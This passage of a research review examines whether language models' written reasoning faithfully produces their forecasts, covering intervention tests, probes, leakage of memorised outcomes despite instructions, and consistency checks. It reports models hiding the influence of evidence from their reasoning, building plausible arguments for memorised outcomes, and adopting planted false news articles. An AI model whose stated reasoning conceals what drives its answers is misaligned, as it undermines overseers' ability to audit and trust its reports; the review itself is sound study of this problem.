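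These examples don't show how often news misleads a model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, search moved the models' average performance from worse than a constant 50% forecast to better on 41 questions, and from better to worse on 11. The newer models still made similar mistakes. Several trusted a launch window relayed on social media over a more recent official statement, and in another case models applied one coin's production schedule to a different coin.

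Wang and colleagues also count it as a failure when models follow a public consensus that proves wrong. In their example, every consensus box-office forecast overestimated a film's opening, and the models gave little weight to the few dissenting forecasts. That may be a failure only in hindsight, because following the consensus could have been the best use of the evidence at the time.

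## Whether the written reasoning produces the number

In the MATS forecast, misreading a set of initials seems to have led the model to a probability of 35%. This assumes that the model used its written argument to reach the number. It might instead have settled on a number as soon as it read the news snippets and then written an argument to match.

### Testing faithfulness by intervention

Reading a model's written reasoning can't show whether that reasoning produced the forecast, because the model could have made up the same words afterwards as an explanation. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes this point about short chains of formal steps, even when each step is consistent with the one before. The paper therefore defines faithfulness by what happens when an experimenter replaces one written step and lets the model continue. The model is using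 what it wrote if the next step follows from the replacement, but not if it follows from the original problem.

The same test would work on a forecast. Suppose a trace gives a 40% chance that OpenAI finishes its preparations by March 15 and a 50% chance that it then files before the deadline, and the model reports 20%. If an experimenter changes the 40% to 80%, a model that relies on the trace should report about 40%. If it still reports 20%, the calculation did not produce the number, even though the original figures multiply to 20%.

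An experimenter can also change the evidence in the prompt and see whether the forecast and the text change together.

| Forecast | Text | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The text reflects the influence of the evidence. |
| Changes | Stays the same | The evidence influenced the forecast, but the text doesn't show it. |
| Stays the same | Changes | The text discusses evidence that made no difference to the forecast. |
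| Stays the same | Stays the same | The evidence didn't matter. |

The second row is a failure of faithfulness. The first row is a weaker result than it looks, because the evidence may have changed the forecast and the text separately. In that case, a reader could learn from the text which evidence mattered, but editing the text would not change the forecast.

### Removing and inserting evidence

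Sarfati and colleagues first removed genuine news articles from a model's prompt and then inserted a false one. The model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, has 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and its developers trained it specifically to forecast. It answers short-answer questions, such as which court would hold the first hearing of a rapper charged with a terror offence, and the prompt usually includes five articles. The model also states the probability that its answer is right, and "forecast" in these results means that probability.

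In the removal test, Sarfati and colleagues took out one article at a time, for 1,303 removals across 354 questions. They ran each prompt three times and averaged the stated confidence. They measured changes in the reasoning by comparing the words and character sequences in the traces, allowing for how much traces differ between runs of the same prompt. Across removals, the size of the forecast shift had a correlation of only 0.22 with the change in the text. The 107 hidden influences mentioned earlier are 23% of the 460 removals that moved the forecast by more than five percentage points.

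This measure of the text is crude. It hardly changes when a trace drops one decisive sentence, but it does change when the same argument is thoroughly reworded. Such errors lower the correlation and could cause some cases to be misclassified.

Chance may also account for some of the 107 cases. Sarfati and colleagues adjusted the text measure for variation between runs, but they used a fixed threshold of 0.05 for the forecast. If the stated confidence varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.066, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard deviation of about 0.054. The averages would then differ by more than 0.05 about 35% of the time, even if the missing article had no influence. The observed share was also 35% (460 of 1,303). If the runs vary that much, many of the "hidden influences" may be random shifts that there was no reason to mention in the text. Comparing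 two sets of runs on the unchanged prompt would show how often chance alone moves the forecast by more than 0.05.

In the insertion test, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions, then judged whether the forecaster's reasoning mentioned the article and whether the reasoning accepted it. The forecaster adopted the false evidence on about 84% of the questions. Its reasoning failed to mention the article in all three runs in only 2.9% of those cases. Counting runs individually, the figure was 3.8%.

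The 2.9% and the 23% aren't directly comparable. The first is a share of the questions on which the false article succeeded, and the second is a share of the removals that moved the forecast. The tests also define disclosure differently, since one required only a mention of the article and the other required a change in wording. A misleading article also probably stands out more than one of five genuine articles with overlapping content.

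The forecaster usually cited the false article and treated it as true, so citing its source did little to improve these forecasts. A careful reader could discover the error by checking the source, but could not check an influence that the written reasoning left out.

### Looking inside the model

Sarfati and colleagues also used probes to look for signs of influence in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something about the model from its activations, in this case whether the model's answer will turn out to be correct. Training the probe does not change the model. The probe outputs a probability, which researchers can compare with the model's stated confidence.

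When the evidence changed, the probe's output followed the forecast more closely than the text did. Shifts in the probe's output correlated at 0.57 with shifts in stated confidence, and the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time. In the 107 cases where the text showed no change, they still moved in the same direction 79% of the time. The probe's output shifted by an average of 0.065 in those cases, compared with 0.088 in other cases with a similar shift in the forecast.

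The contrast between 0.57 and 0.22 exaggerates the probe's advantage, because the 0.57 covers removals and insertions while the 0.22 covers only removals. False articles moved most forecasts, and mixing cases with large and small shifts tends to raise a correlation. The probe and the stated confidence also both estimate the probability that the answer is right, so a random difference between runs could move both. And a probe can't identify which article caused a shift, so an auditor would still have to remove the articles one by one.

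Probes had a clearer advantage in calibration. The table compares them with stated confidence for the Eternis model and for two general-purpose models that Sarfati and colleagues did not modify. The ranking columns show how often a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | Ranking, stated | Ranking, probe |
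|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 76% | 76% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 67% | 77% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 69% | 78% |

The Eternis model was badly overconfident when it stated high confidence. Answers it gave about 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those it gave 75% were right only 44% of the time. The probe avoided most of this error. It also did better than stated confidence on two sets of questions from other news sources, though its calibration error on one of them was still 0.140, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence.

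Sarfati and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the model contains a better estimate than the one it reports. For the Eternis model, the ranking figures make that doubtful, because the probe was no better than the stated confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The probe's only advantage was better calibration, which it had learned from thousands of questions with known outcomes. A table that converted stated confidences into corrected ones, such as 75% into 44%, might have achieved the same. In a separate test on mathematics problems, Sarfati and colleagues corrected one model's stated confidence in a similar way, and the corrected confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

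The case is stronger for the GLM models, since rescaling can't improve a ranking. Some of their traces contained a draft answer or a probability before the final one, which could have helped the probe. Without those traces, the probe's advantage in ranking was still clear for GLM-4.5-Air, at 11 percentage points, but within the margin of error for GLM-4.7-Flash.

### Answering before reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues tested more directly what the reasoning contributes by preventing it. They gave the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B an empty reasoning section, so that it had to answer at once, and compared the results with ordinary runs.

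On the main test set of 302 questions, the model's immediate answer matched its most common answer after reasoning 67% of the time. On two sets of more recent news questions, it matched 64% and 56% of the time. The questions also ranked similarly by the model's average confidence with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main set and 0.87 and 0.78 on the other two.

Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the main set and by less on the other two. It usually concentrated more probability on the answer the model already thought most likely. When that answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning only 4% of the time and ended on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. In most of these failures, the model had not considered the right answer.

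The articles in the prompt seem to matter far more than the reasoning. The smaller Eternis model was right at least 86% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and only about 30% of the time when they didn't. Part of that gap must come from the questions, because articles are more likely to mention the answer in advance when the outcome is already fairly predictable. Still, the gap is consistent with the model taking its answer from the articles and the reasoning adding little.

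For the same reason, the immediate answers can show where more reasoning would be wasted. After reasoning, the model was right 56% of the time when nearly all the probability had been on one candidate, but only 13% of the time when the candidates had been evenly matched. In the evenly matched cases, the correct answer rarely appeared in the articles. Sarfati and colleagues skipped the reasoning when the immediate answer looked settled, which cut the generated text by 30–47% without a measurable loss of accuracy.

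These results don't prove that the written reasoning has no effect on the answer. The 67% match needs a baseline, because ordinary runs of a model also disagree with one another. The smaller Eternis model's answers varied so much that even at the most predictable setting only 66% of runs gave the most common answer. A model may also have two ways of reaching the same answer, so it can still use one when the other is blocked. A person who can see at a glance that 19 × 5 is a little under 100 may still get the exact answer by working it out on paper. To show that the written reasoning does nothing, an experimenter would have to replace it with different reasoning and find that the answer stayed the same.

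The Eternis models are also small and specialised, and their training rewarded accurate forecasts, which may have taught them to reach an answer quickly. Larger models may depend more on their written reasoning for hard questions, but they can also do more without it. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, could answer about half of the questions that take people roughly three minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining improves this ability.

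There is some evidence from general-purpose models that reasoning tends to defend the first answer. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, started from a rule of rational belief: a forecaster should not be able to predict which way its own opinion will move. If someone at 70% expects to be at 80% after thinking further, they should say 80% now. He and colleagues had GPT-4o read off the probability expressed at each stage of a model's reasoning, then fitted the line

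change in probability = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × earlier probability

For a rational forecaster, *β*₁ is zero. A positive value means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, whatever the evidence. With *β*₁ at 0.04, a forecast at 80% moves, on average, two percentage points further upwards in one step than a forecast at 30%. Random mistakes in reading the earlier probability would push *β*₁ down, so they can't explain a positive result.

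He et al. tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on forecasting questions, each with three different prompts. All 18 values of *β*₁ were positive, 15 of them significantly so, and the average was 0.037. Higher values were associated with worse Brier scores. At a *β*₁ of zero, the typical score was slightly better than the 0.25 that always forecasting 50% would give, and at 0.04 it was slightly worse.

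One of the three prompts told the models to stick to their first view, which inflates the average. Without that prompt, the average is 0.025, still above zero. Forecasts with more predictable movement had worse scores. This is evidence against the harmless explanation for a positive value, that the first probability was not extreme enough and the reasoning corrected it, because those forecasts should then have had better scores.

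### Knowledge that the text leaves out

An outcome that a model has already learned can influence a forecast in the same hidden way as a news article. Researchers testing models on old questions sometimes tell the models to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this by giving nine of them 477 yes/no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these questions, 201 resolved before any model's training data ended, and 276 resolved after every model's training data ended. They prompted the models to use only information available before 2023.

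The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in the models' performance between the two sets of questions. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn the outcomes of famous events too thoroughly to ignore them.

They then asked the models to write out their reasoning under the same instruction and had GPT-4o check the reasoning on the older questions for coherence and references to later events.

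| Models | Coherent traces | Traces without later references | Remaining gap in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained to reason | 99.4% | 98.8% | 0.097 |
| Six others | 96.7% | 98.2% | 0.067 |

Nearly all the traces appeared to follow the instructions. Open references to later events were too rare to explain the gap. Even if the 1.8% of traces that contained them had received perfect scores instead of 0.25, the average would have improved by less than 0.005. The rest of the advantage must have come from traces in which GPT-4o found no violations. GPT-4o could have missed some, but human annotators agreed with it on 94% of a sample of 36.

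Li and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and orderly reasoning together, teaches models to build plausible arguments for outcomes they have memorised. This is a guess, because one of the groups compared has only three models. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may simply have memorised more than the smaller models in the other group. The labels are questionable too, since the "others" include Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which can also reason before they answer. Coherent traces clearly did not stop models from relying on memorised outcomes, but we don't yet know whether training models to reason makes the problem worse.

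The later questions may just have been harder, which could explain the main result, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions. Questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024 fell within the training period of DeepSeek V3.2 but after that of GPT-5.1. On these, DeepSeek V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had a score of 0.204. On questions that neither model could have known about, DeepSeek V3.2 did worse, scoring 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21, so it wasn't the better forecaster in general.

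Two further checks suggest that question difficulty does not explain the models' worse scores on later questions. Each model's scores worsened abruptly at the end of its own training period, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 in September 2024 and 0.17 for DeepSeek V3.2 in January 2025. If difficulty were the cause, both should have got worse at the same time. Human forecasters on Metaculus also found the earlier and later questions about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. Some difference in difficulty may remain, but 0.011 is far too small to account for the models' gap.

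Single traces are much less conclusive. Li and colleagues quote one in which Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, on the grounds that such ceasefires are rare. The answer was right, but a forecaster who didn't know the outcome could easily have given it. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash was certain that a new country would join NATO in 2023 because the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession. There the model openly used knowledge it was not allowed to use. Hidden use of such knowledge shows up only in averages over many questions, so a reader with one well-argued forecast cannot detect it.

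### Auditing a forecast and predicting its accuracy

How much this matters depends on what a reader wants from a rationale. One use is to audit the forecast, by checking its facts and working out how the probability should change if one of them is wrong. An unfaithful rationale can't support this kind of check, however good its argument is. Suppose a rationale gives OpenAI a 20% chance of filing by March 15 because the company has not yet hired any banks, and the reader learns that it hired them a month ago. The reader would naturally raise the probability. But if the model took its 20% from a market price, and traders already knew about the banks, the number needed no correction and raising it makes the forecast worse.

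A rationale can also be used to predict how accurate the forecast will be. Even an unfaithful rationale can do that if the same knowledge leads to both a good argument and a good number. The probes fit this explanation, because they could distinguish right answers from wrong ones about as well from the prompt alone as after the model had finished reasoning. Much of what determined the model's success was therefore in place before it began reasoning. Human rationales may work the same way. The correlations that Karvetski and colleagues found would be just as useful for choosing forecasters if people had decided on their numbers first and written their reasons later.

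An evaluator has to establish a correlation between reasoning quality and forecast accuracy on questions whose outcomes the model could not have learned. On older questions, a model that remembers the outcome can write a coherent argument for the right answer, so good arguments and good scores will appear together. A reader who relied on that pattern would also trust coherent arguments about future events, where the model has no remembered outcome to draw on.

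## Whether forecasts that fit together are more accurate

Consistency checks don't need outcomes, so they also work on questions about the future, whose answers no model can have memorised. Contradictions often arise because a model answers related questions separately, without access to its other answers.

### What a contradiction proves

The simplest rules are negation and implication. The chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%, and if one event implies another, the first can't be more likely than the second. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least one percentage point at 40% and by at least five at 50%. At least one of these numbers is wrong, because every win by at least five points is also a win by at least one.

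The numbers alone don't show which one. The smallest change that removes the contradiction, measured by squared distance, is to set both to 45%. If the best available probabilities are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, it improves the second forecast but spoils the first, which was exactly right. Even then, the total squared error falls, from 0.04 to 0.025. For rules like these two, that always happens. If *c* stands for the nearest consistent probabilities, then

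Σ(*p* − *q*)² ≥ Σ(*c* − *q*)² + Σ(*p* − *c*)²

The last term is the minimum amount of avoidable error implied by the contradiction. It is zero when the forecasts are consistent, even though they may still be badly wrong.

### Scoring contradictions by betting profit

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* scores contradictions among a model's forecasts by treating its probabilities as prices in a betting market. If the prices contradict each other, a trader can place bets that make money however the events turn out. The score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

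A trader who moves the price of an event from *p* to *p*′ receives ln *p*′ − ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*′) − ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. The model that gave the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each sets both prices at 60%. If one of the two parties is sure to win, a trader can guarantee a profit by moving both prices to 50%. The trader loses 0.182 on the winning party (ln 0.5 − ln 0.6) and gains 0.223 on the losing party (ln 0.5 − ln 0.4), for a profit of 0.041 whichever party wins. No other bets guarantee more.

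For forecasts *a* and *b* of an event and its opposite, the general formula is

guaranteed profit = −2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

which is zero only when the two add up to 100%. Models rarely give exactly the same number twice, so the paper tolerates small contradictions and counts a check as failed only if the profit is at least 0.01. Forecasts of 50% and 60% are just over that limit. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they allow a profit of 0.057, because an error of ten points matters more when the probability is close to zero.

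### Correlations with accuracy in 2024

The paper applied ten such checks to eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. Some questions came from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model generated others from news articles. The table shows how the average profit on seven of the checks correlated with the Brier score. A positive correlation means that forecasters with more contradictions had worse scores.

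| Check | What it requires | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A add up to 100%. | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | A reworded question gets the same answer. | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | If A implies B, A is no likelier than B. | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Expected evidence | The chance of A equals its average chance with and without B, weighted by the chance of B. | 0.20 | −0.11 |
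| Both events | The chance of A and B together fits their separate chances. | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both. | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | The same rule holds for three events. | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Scores on the negation check, the most obvious one, correlated with accuracy on one set of questions, but the correlation was in the wrong direction on the other. Scores on the conditional checks correlated well with accuracy on both sets. If a model gives OpenAI a 40% chance of finishing its preparations and a 50% chance of filing once it has, the conditional check tests whether the model also gives a 20% chance that OpenAI does both.

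The example of a forecaster who answers 50% to every question helps explain the difference. This forecaster knows nothing but passes seven of the ten checks, including negation, paraphrase and implication. It fails both conditional checks. In the simpler one, a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of B if A happens imply a 25% chance of both, but the forecaster says 50%. A trader could guarantee a profit of 0.069 against these three forecasts, about seven times the limit. A model therefore can't do well on the conditional checks just by staying close to 50%.

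General ability may account for much of the overall correlation. The forecasters' Brier scores also correlated with their error rates on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, at 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks. The conditional checks correlated clearly more strongly with Brier scores than MMLU did, but picking the best of ten checks on a handful of models exaggerates how well that check would do on other models. The results are also for 2024 models. Even o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, failed the negation check more than half the time on both sets of questions.

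Consistency can be a sign of skill in people too. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) cite evidence in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* that more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate. They also developed a questionnaire to measure this coherence.

The expected-evidence check had almost no relation to accuracy, but He and colleagues did find a relation using a test based on the same principle. Their test tracked how a model's opinion actually changed, while this check compares answers to separate hypothetical questions.

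The same paper replaced GPT-4o mini's probabilities with the trader's consistent ones. The new forecasts contradicted each other less on the checks used for the correction, but they were not reliably more accurate, as measured by the Brier score, or more consistent on other checks.

### Consistent models with poor forecasts

On Prophet Arena, a model forecasts every possible outcome of an event, such as each team's chance of winning a basketball championship. Yang and colleagues used these forecasts to score 21 models on two kinds of consistency. The first score is the share of events for which the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to about 100%. The second uses chains of outcomes in which each implies the next. For example, a bitcoin price above $220,000 implies one above $200,000, so it can't be more likely. The table compares five of the models.

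| Model | Mutually exclusive outcomes | Logical chains | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.303 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.224 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.994 | 0.901 | 0.189 |
| o3 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.188 |

All 21 models scored at least 0.993 on mutually exclusive outcomes, so this score can't distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score but the worst Brier score, worse than always forecasting 50%. Scores on logical chains varied more, from 0.901 to 0.999, but their correlation with the Brier score was only 0.04. Grok 3 Mini had the lowest chain score and one of the better Brier scores.

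These scores are also high because the test is easy. A model that forecasts all the outcomes of an event together can adjust the probabilities until they add up to 100%. Yuan and colleagues instead gave GPT-5.1 access to web search and asked it about each outcome separately. The probabilities it gave to an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100% (the root mean square). For sets of three or more mutually exclusive outcomes, the typical difference was about 47 points.

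FutureSearch writes that frontier agents rarely fail such checks outright, but it gives no failure rates. Its agents are mostly newer than GPT-5.1 and spend several minutes researching each question, which may make their answers more stable. The results for GPT-5.1 show that logical contradictions persisted after the models of 2024.

### Implausible combinations

Forecasts can obey every rule of probability and still be hard to believe together. In an example from FutureSearch, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts pass the implication check, because 7% is less than 8%. But they imply an 88% chance that Austria is among the targets if Russia invades any such country. A sensible correction would raise the 8% a little and lower the 7% a lot.

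In 2026, FutureSearch automated this kind of repair. A reviewing model looks for themes that connect an agent's forecasts and revises forecasts that don't fit together. It works through the questions in order of forecast date and uses only those that the agent could already have seen. The inconsistency score is the average number of percentage points by which the reviewer changes a forecast. The scores are small partly because most questions have no related ones and, according to FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast*, the reviewer doesn't change the forecasts for those questions.

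FutureSearch tested nine agents on 1,430 yes/no questions that had already resolved. The most accurate agent, built on Claude Opus 5, also needed the least repair to make its forecasts consistent, at 0.96 points per question. The least accurate, built on Claude Sonnet 5, needed the most, at 2.04 points. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

This is much stronger than the relation in Prophet Arena's scores, but it is based on only nine agents. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.97, and even that assumes the agents are independent, though some use the same model, such as two configurations of Claude Opus 4.8.

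Differences in the inconsistency score were statistically significant for 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for the Brier score. The inconsistency score has less noise because it doesn't depend on how events turn out. But that doesn't necessarily make it a measure of accuracy, since the average length of the rationales might distinguish even more pairs without showing which agent forecasts better. The stronger evidence that inconsistency is related to accuracy is that both measures rank Opus 5 clearly first and Sonnet 5 last, although the difference in Brier score between Sonnet 5 and the agent just above it was not statistically significant.

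### Gains from repair

FutureSearch also scored the forecasts after repair. The Brier score improved for all nine agents, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, and four of the gains were statistically significant.

| Agent | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0031 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0027 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0026 |
| GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's own agent software | 0.0017 |

Across all agents, the average gain on forecasts that the reviewer changed was 0.0048. Agents that needed more repair generally gained more from it, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. The gains are small but useful among the leading agents, where about 0.003 separates second place from fourth.

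In eight revisions, the reviewer reached one number in its reasoning but recorded another, nearly always just the first digit. A conclusion of 35%, for example, would be recorded as 3%. FutureSearch corrected all eight of these alignment failures to match the written reasoning. An error of 32 points on one question changes an agent's average by only about 0.02 points, so these cases hardly affect the comparison between agents, though such an error would be serious for someone relying on that one forecast.

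### Coherence or a second opinion

The reviewer may improve forecasts by adding knowledge as well as coherence. FutureSearch writes that noticing the problem with Austria takes no forecasting talent, but it takes some knowledge of Europe. Someone who knew only the two probabilities and that Austria is a European country would have no reason to object. The reviewer also has to make its own forecast to decide how far to lower the 7%.

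The inconsistency score may therefore partly measure how much an agent disagrees with the reviewer. If the reviewer is a good forecaster, agents that disagree with it more will tend to be less accurate, and moving their forecasts towards its opinion will improve them. FutureSearch could then have got both of its results even if coherence made no difference. The same would be true if the reviewer had learned some of the outcomes in training. FutureSearch tested Claude Opus 5 for leakage as a forecaster, which doesn't rule out leakage in the reviewer.

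FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the result, because the repair step is part of its product. It published the analysis code and lets readers inspect the changes for five of the nine agents, so outsiders can check some of the work. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* also presents results from the benchmark, but it takes them from FutureSearch's page, so it is not an independent test.

FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) treats public tournaments as the decisive test because the company can't grade its own work there. When FutureSearch wrote this, its agent was leading 163 bots in Metaculus's summer tournament. The ranking is good evidence that the whole system works, but it can't show how much the repair step contributes, because no version without that step competed.

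### Testing coherence separately

Yuan and colleagues at MIT and the investment firm Bridgewater provide a better test of whether consistency itself improves forecasts. They took 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026 and had Claude Opus 4.7 write related questions for each one, such as its negation or versions with a higher threshold. The resulting groups averaged about seven questions. GPT-5.1 forecast each question separately and gave a short explanation with reasons for and against.

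They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6, to revise each forecast after reading the probabilities and explanations for the whole group. Training penalised inaccurate forecasts, contradictions and large departures from GPT-5.1's original numbers. On the test questions, the Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, and contradictions fell by 82–90%, depending on the type.

Yuan and colleagues also tested versions with one component removed and several simpler methods. The table shows each method's change from the original forecasts. The last column combines negation with larger sets of mutually exclusive outcomes.

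| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No penalty for contradictions in training | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten forecasts of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| No written explanations | −2.7% | −82% |
| Simple average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
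| GPT-5.1 told to make the probabilities consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

Here, either consistency or accuracy could clearly fall without much change in the other. Removing the penalty for contradictions made them much more common but did not make the forecasts measurably less accurate. Removing the explanations eliminated most of the improvement in accuracy, but the forecasts remained almost as consistent as with the full method.

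The last two methods removed every contradiction. Moving to the nearest consistent probabilities improved the Brier score slightly. The geometric guarantee covers only the total error in a group of questions, so the forecast for the one scored question can still get worse. GPT-5.1's revisions had no such guarantee, because it could return any consistent set of probabilities, and they made the forecasts less accurate.

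Even the related questions contributed little to accuracy. Forecasts made after reading ten separate forecasts of the same question, with their explanations, were almost as accurate as those made after reading forecasts of related questions, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The full method's advantage over a simple average of ten forecasts was not statistically significant either. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using more reasoning and evidence about the question, rather than from making its answer fit with the answers to other questions.

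This result is compatible with FutureSearch's correlation, because Yuan and colleagues compared ways of revising one model's forecasts and did not rank different forecasters. An agent that understands the world better may well give forecasts that are both more accurate and more consistent. But the experiment makes it more plausible that FutureSearch's repairs help mainly because the forecasts get a second opinion. FutureSearch could test this by giving its reviewer the same forecasts in groups of unrelated questions. If the revisions still improved the Brier score by as much, the improvement would not be due to coherence.

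## What happens when models are made to reason more or better

If good reasoning causes good forecasts, making a model reason better should lower its Brier score. Experiments can test this more directly than correlations between forecasters can. Researchers have tried to change models' reasoning by rewording prompts, letting models read one another's rationales, and training the models.

### Telling models how to reason

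In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain one that only asked for a probability. They tested each prompt with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B on 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The models had no access to news. The table gives some of the results. With the plain prompt, the average forecast was 45.3%.

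| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Think in frequencies (out of 100 similar cases) | −0.014 | 42.7% |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | 42.8% |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 43.5% |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 | 44.8% |
| Simulate a debate | −0.003 | 46.2% |
| Start with a prior and update it (Bayesian reasoning) | +0.030 | 47.6% |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 | 47.0% |

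After correction for multiple tests, only the last two instructions differed significantly from the plain prompt, and both made the forecasts worse. The frequency instruction would have counted as an improvement if tested alone (p = 0.01), but its corrected p-value is 0.13. The published table gives 0.77, apparently because the correction was applied twice. A simpler analysis found significant gains from frequencies, base rates and stating a general principle first, but it treats four models' answers to the same question as independent, although they all depend on the same outcome.

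Small benefits remain possible. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.0055, so the study had 80% power only for changes of about 0.015 or more, even before correction. It could easily have missed a real gain of 0.01 from base rates.

The Bayesian instruction seems to have spread the models' forecasts out more without making them track outcomes more closely. The variance of the forecasts rose from 0.034 to 0.063, which by itself would worsen the Brier score by about 0.028, and the score worsened by about that much. Step-by-step reasoning also raised the variance, by 0.015, but the score did not get worse, so the forecasts must have tended to move toward the outcomes.

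Some of the apparent gains may have nothing to do with reasoning. The instructions with the best scores also produced some of the lowest forecasts. In the published averages for all 37 instructions, the average forecast and the change in Brier score have a correlation of 0.66, and leaving out the two harmful instructions barely changes that figure. If 35% of the questions resolved yes, for example, lowering the average forecast from 45.3% to 42.7% would by itself improve the Brier score by about 0.005, a third of the gain from frequencies.

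*Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* identified this problem in 2024. It tested PaLM 2 on 78 events from Google's internal prediction market, about a quarter of which happened. With a plain prompt, the model had a Brier score of 0.122, better than the market's 0.133 and better than its score with any forecasting strategy, including base rates (0.156) and arguments for both sides (0.155). The researchers then reworded each event as its opposite and subtracted the model's answer from 100%. The average forecast rose from 25% to 40%, and the Brier score worsened to 0.181. PaLM 2 tended to give low probabilities to whatever the question described, which improved its score on the original questions because most of the events did not happen.

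A second study by Schoenegger and colleagues, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, tested 18 longer prompts that combined instructions, including some written by OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt-writing tools. None significantly improved the score either. One prompt, written by superforecasters, told the model to think of related events and estimate the odds given each one. It made the score worse by 0.023.

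These models were from 2024 and had little to reason about. One question asked whether the temperature at a French airport would be higher a week later. Without a weather forecast, careful argument does little to answer that.

### Reading one another's rationales

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* tested a different way to improve reasoning. Groups of three models forecast separately, read each other's rationales and probabilities, then forecast again. Some groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others of three copies of one model. Either every member received all the background information, or each received a different part of it. The table shows the Brier score of each group's median forecast.

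| Group | Information | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Shared | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.014 |
| Different models | Divided | 0.153 | 0.145 | 0.26 |
| Copies of one model | Shared | 0.171 | 0.177 | 0.12 |
| Copies of one model | Divided | 0.169 | 0.170 | 0.90 |

Deliberation helped only groups of different models, and the one significant result would narrowly miss the 5% threshold after correction for four comparisons. Groups of copies of the same model are a useful control, since they did the same extra reading and writing without any gain. The background information, summarised from Metaculus comments, did not significantly improve the first forecasts, so pooling it probably doesn't explain the gain.

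The models received one another's numbers as well as their arguments, and the numbers alone could improve a median. If three models forecast 10%, 20% and 60%, their median is 20%. If all three then move to the group's average, the median becomes 30%, even if the rationales had no effect. Repeating the experiment with only the numbers would show how much the arguments contribute. In the experiment by researchers at MIT and Bridgewater, removing the written explanations eliminated most of the improvement, which suggests that arguments can help a model trained to use them.

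### Rewarding the outcome

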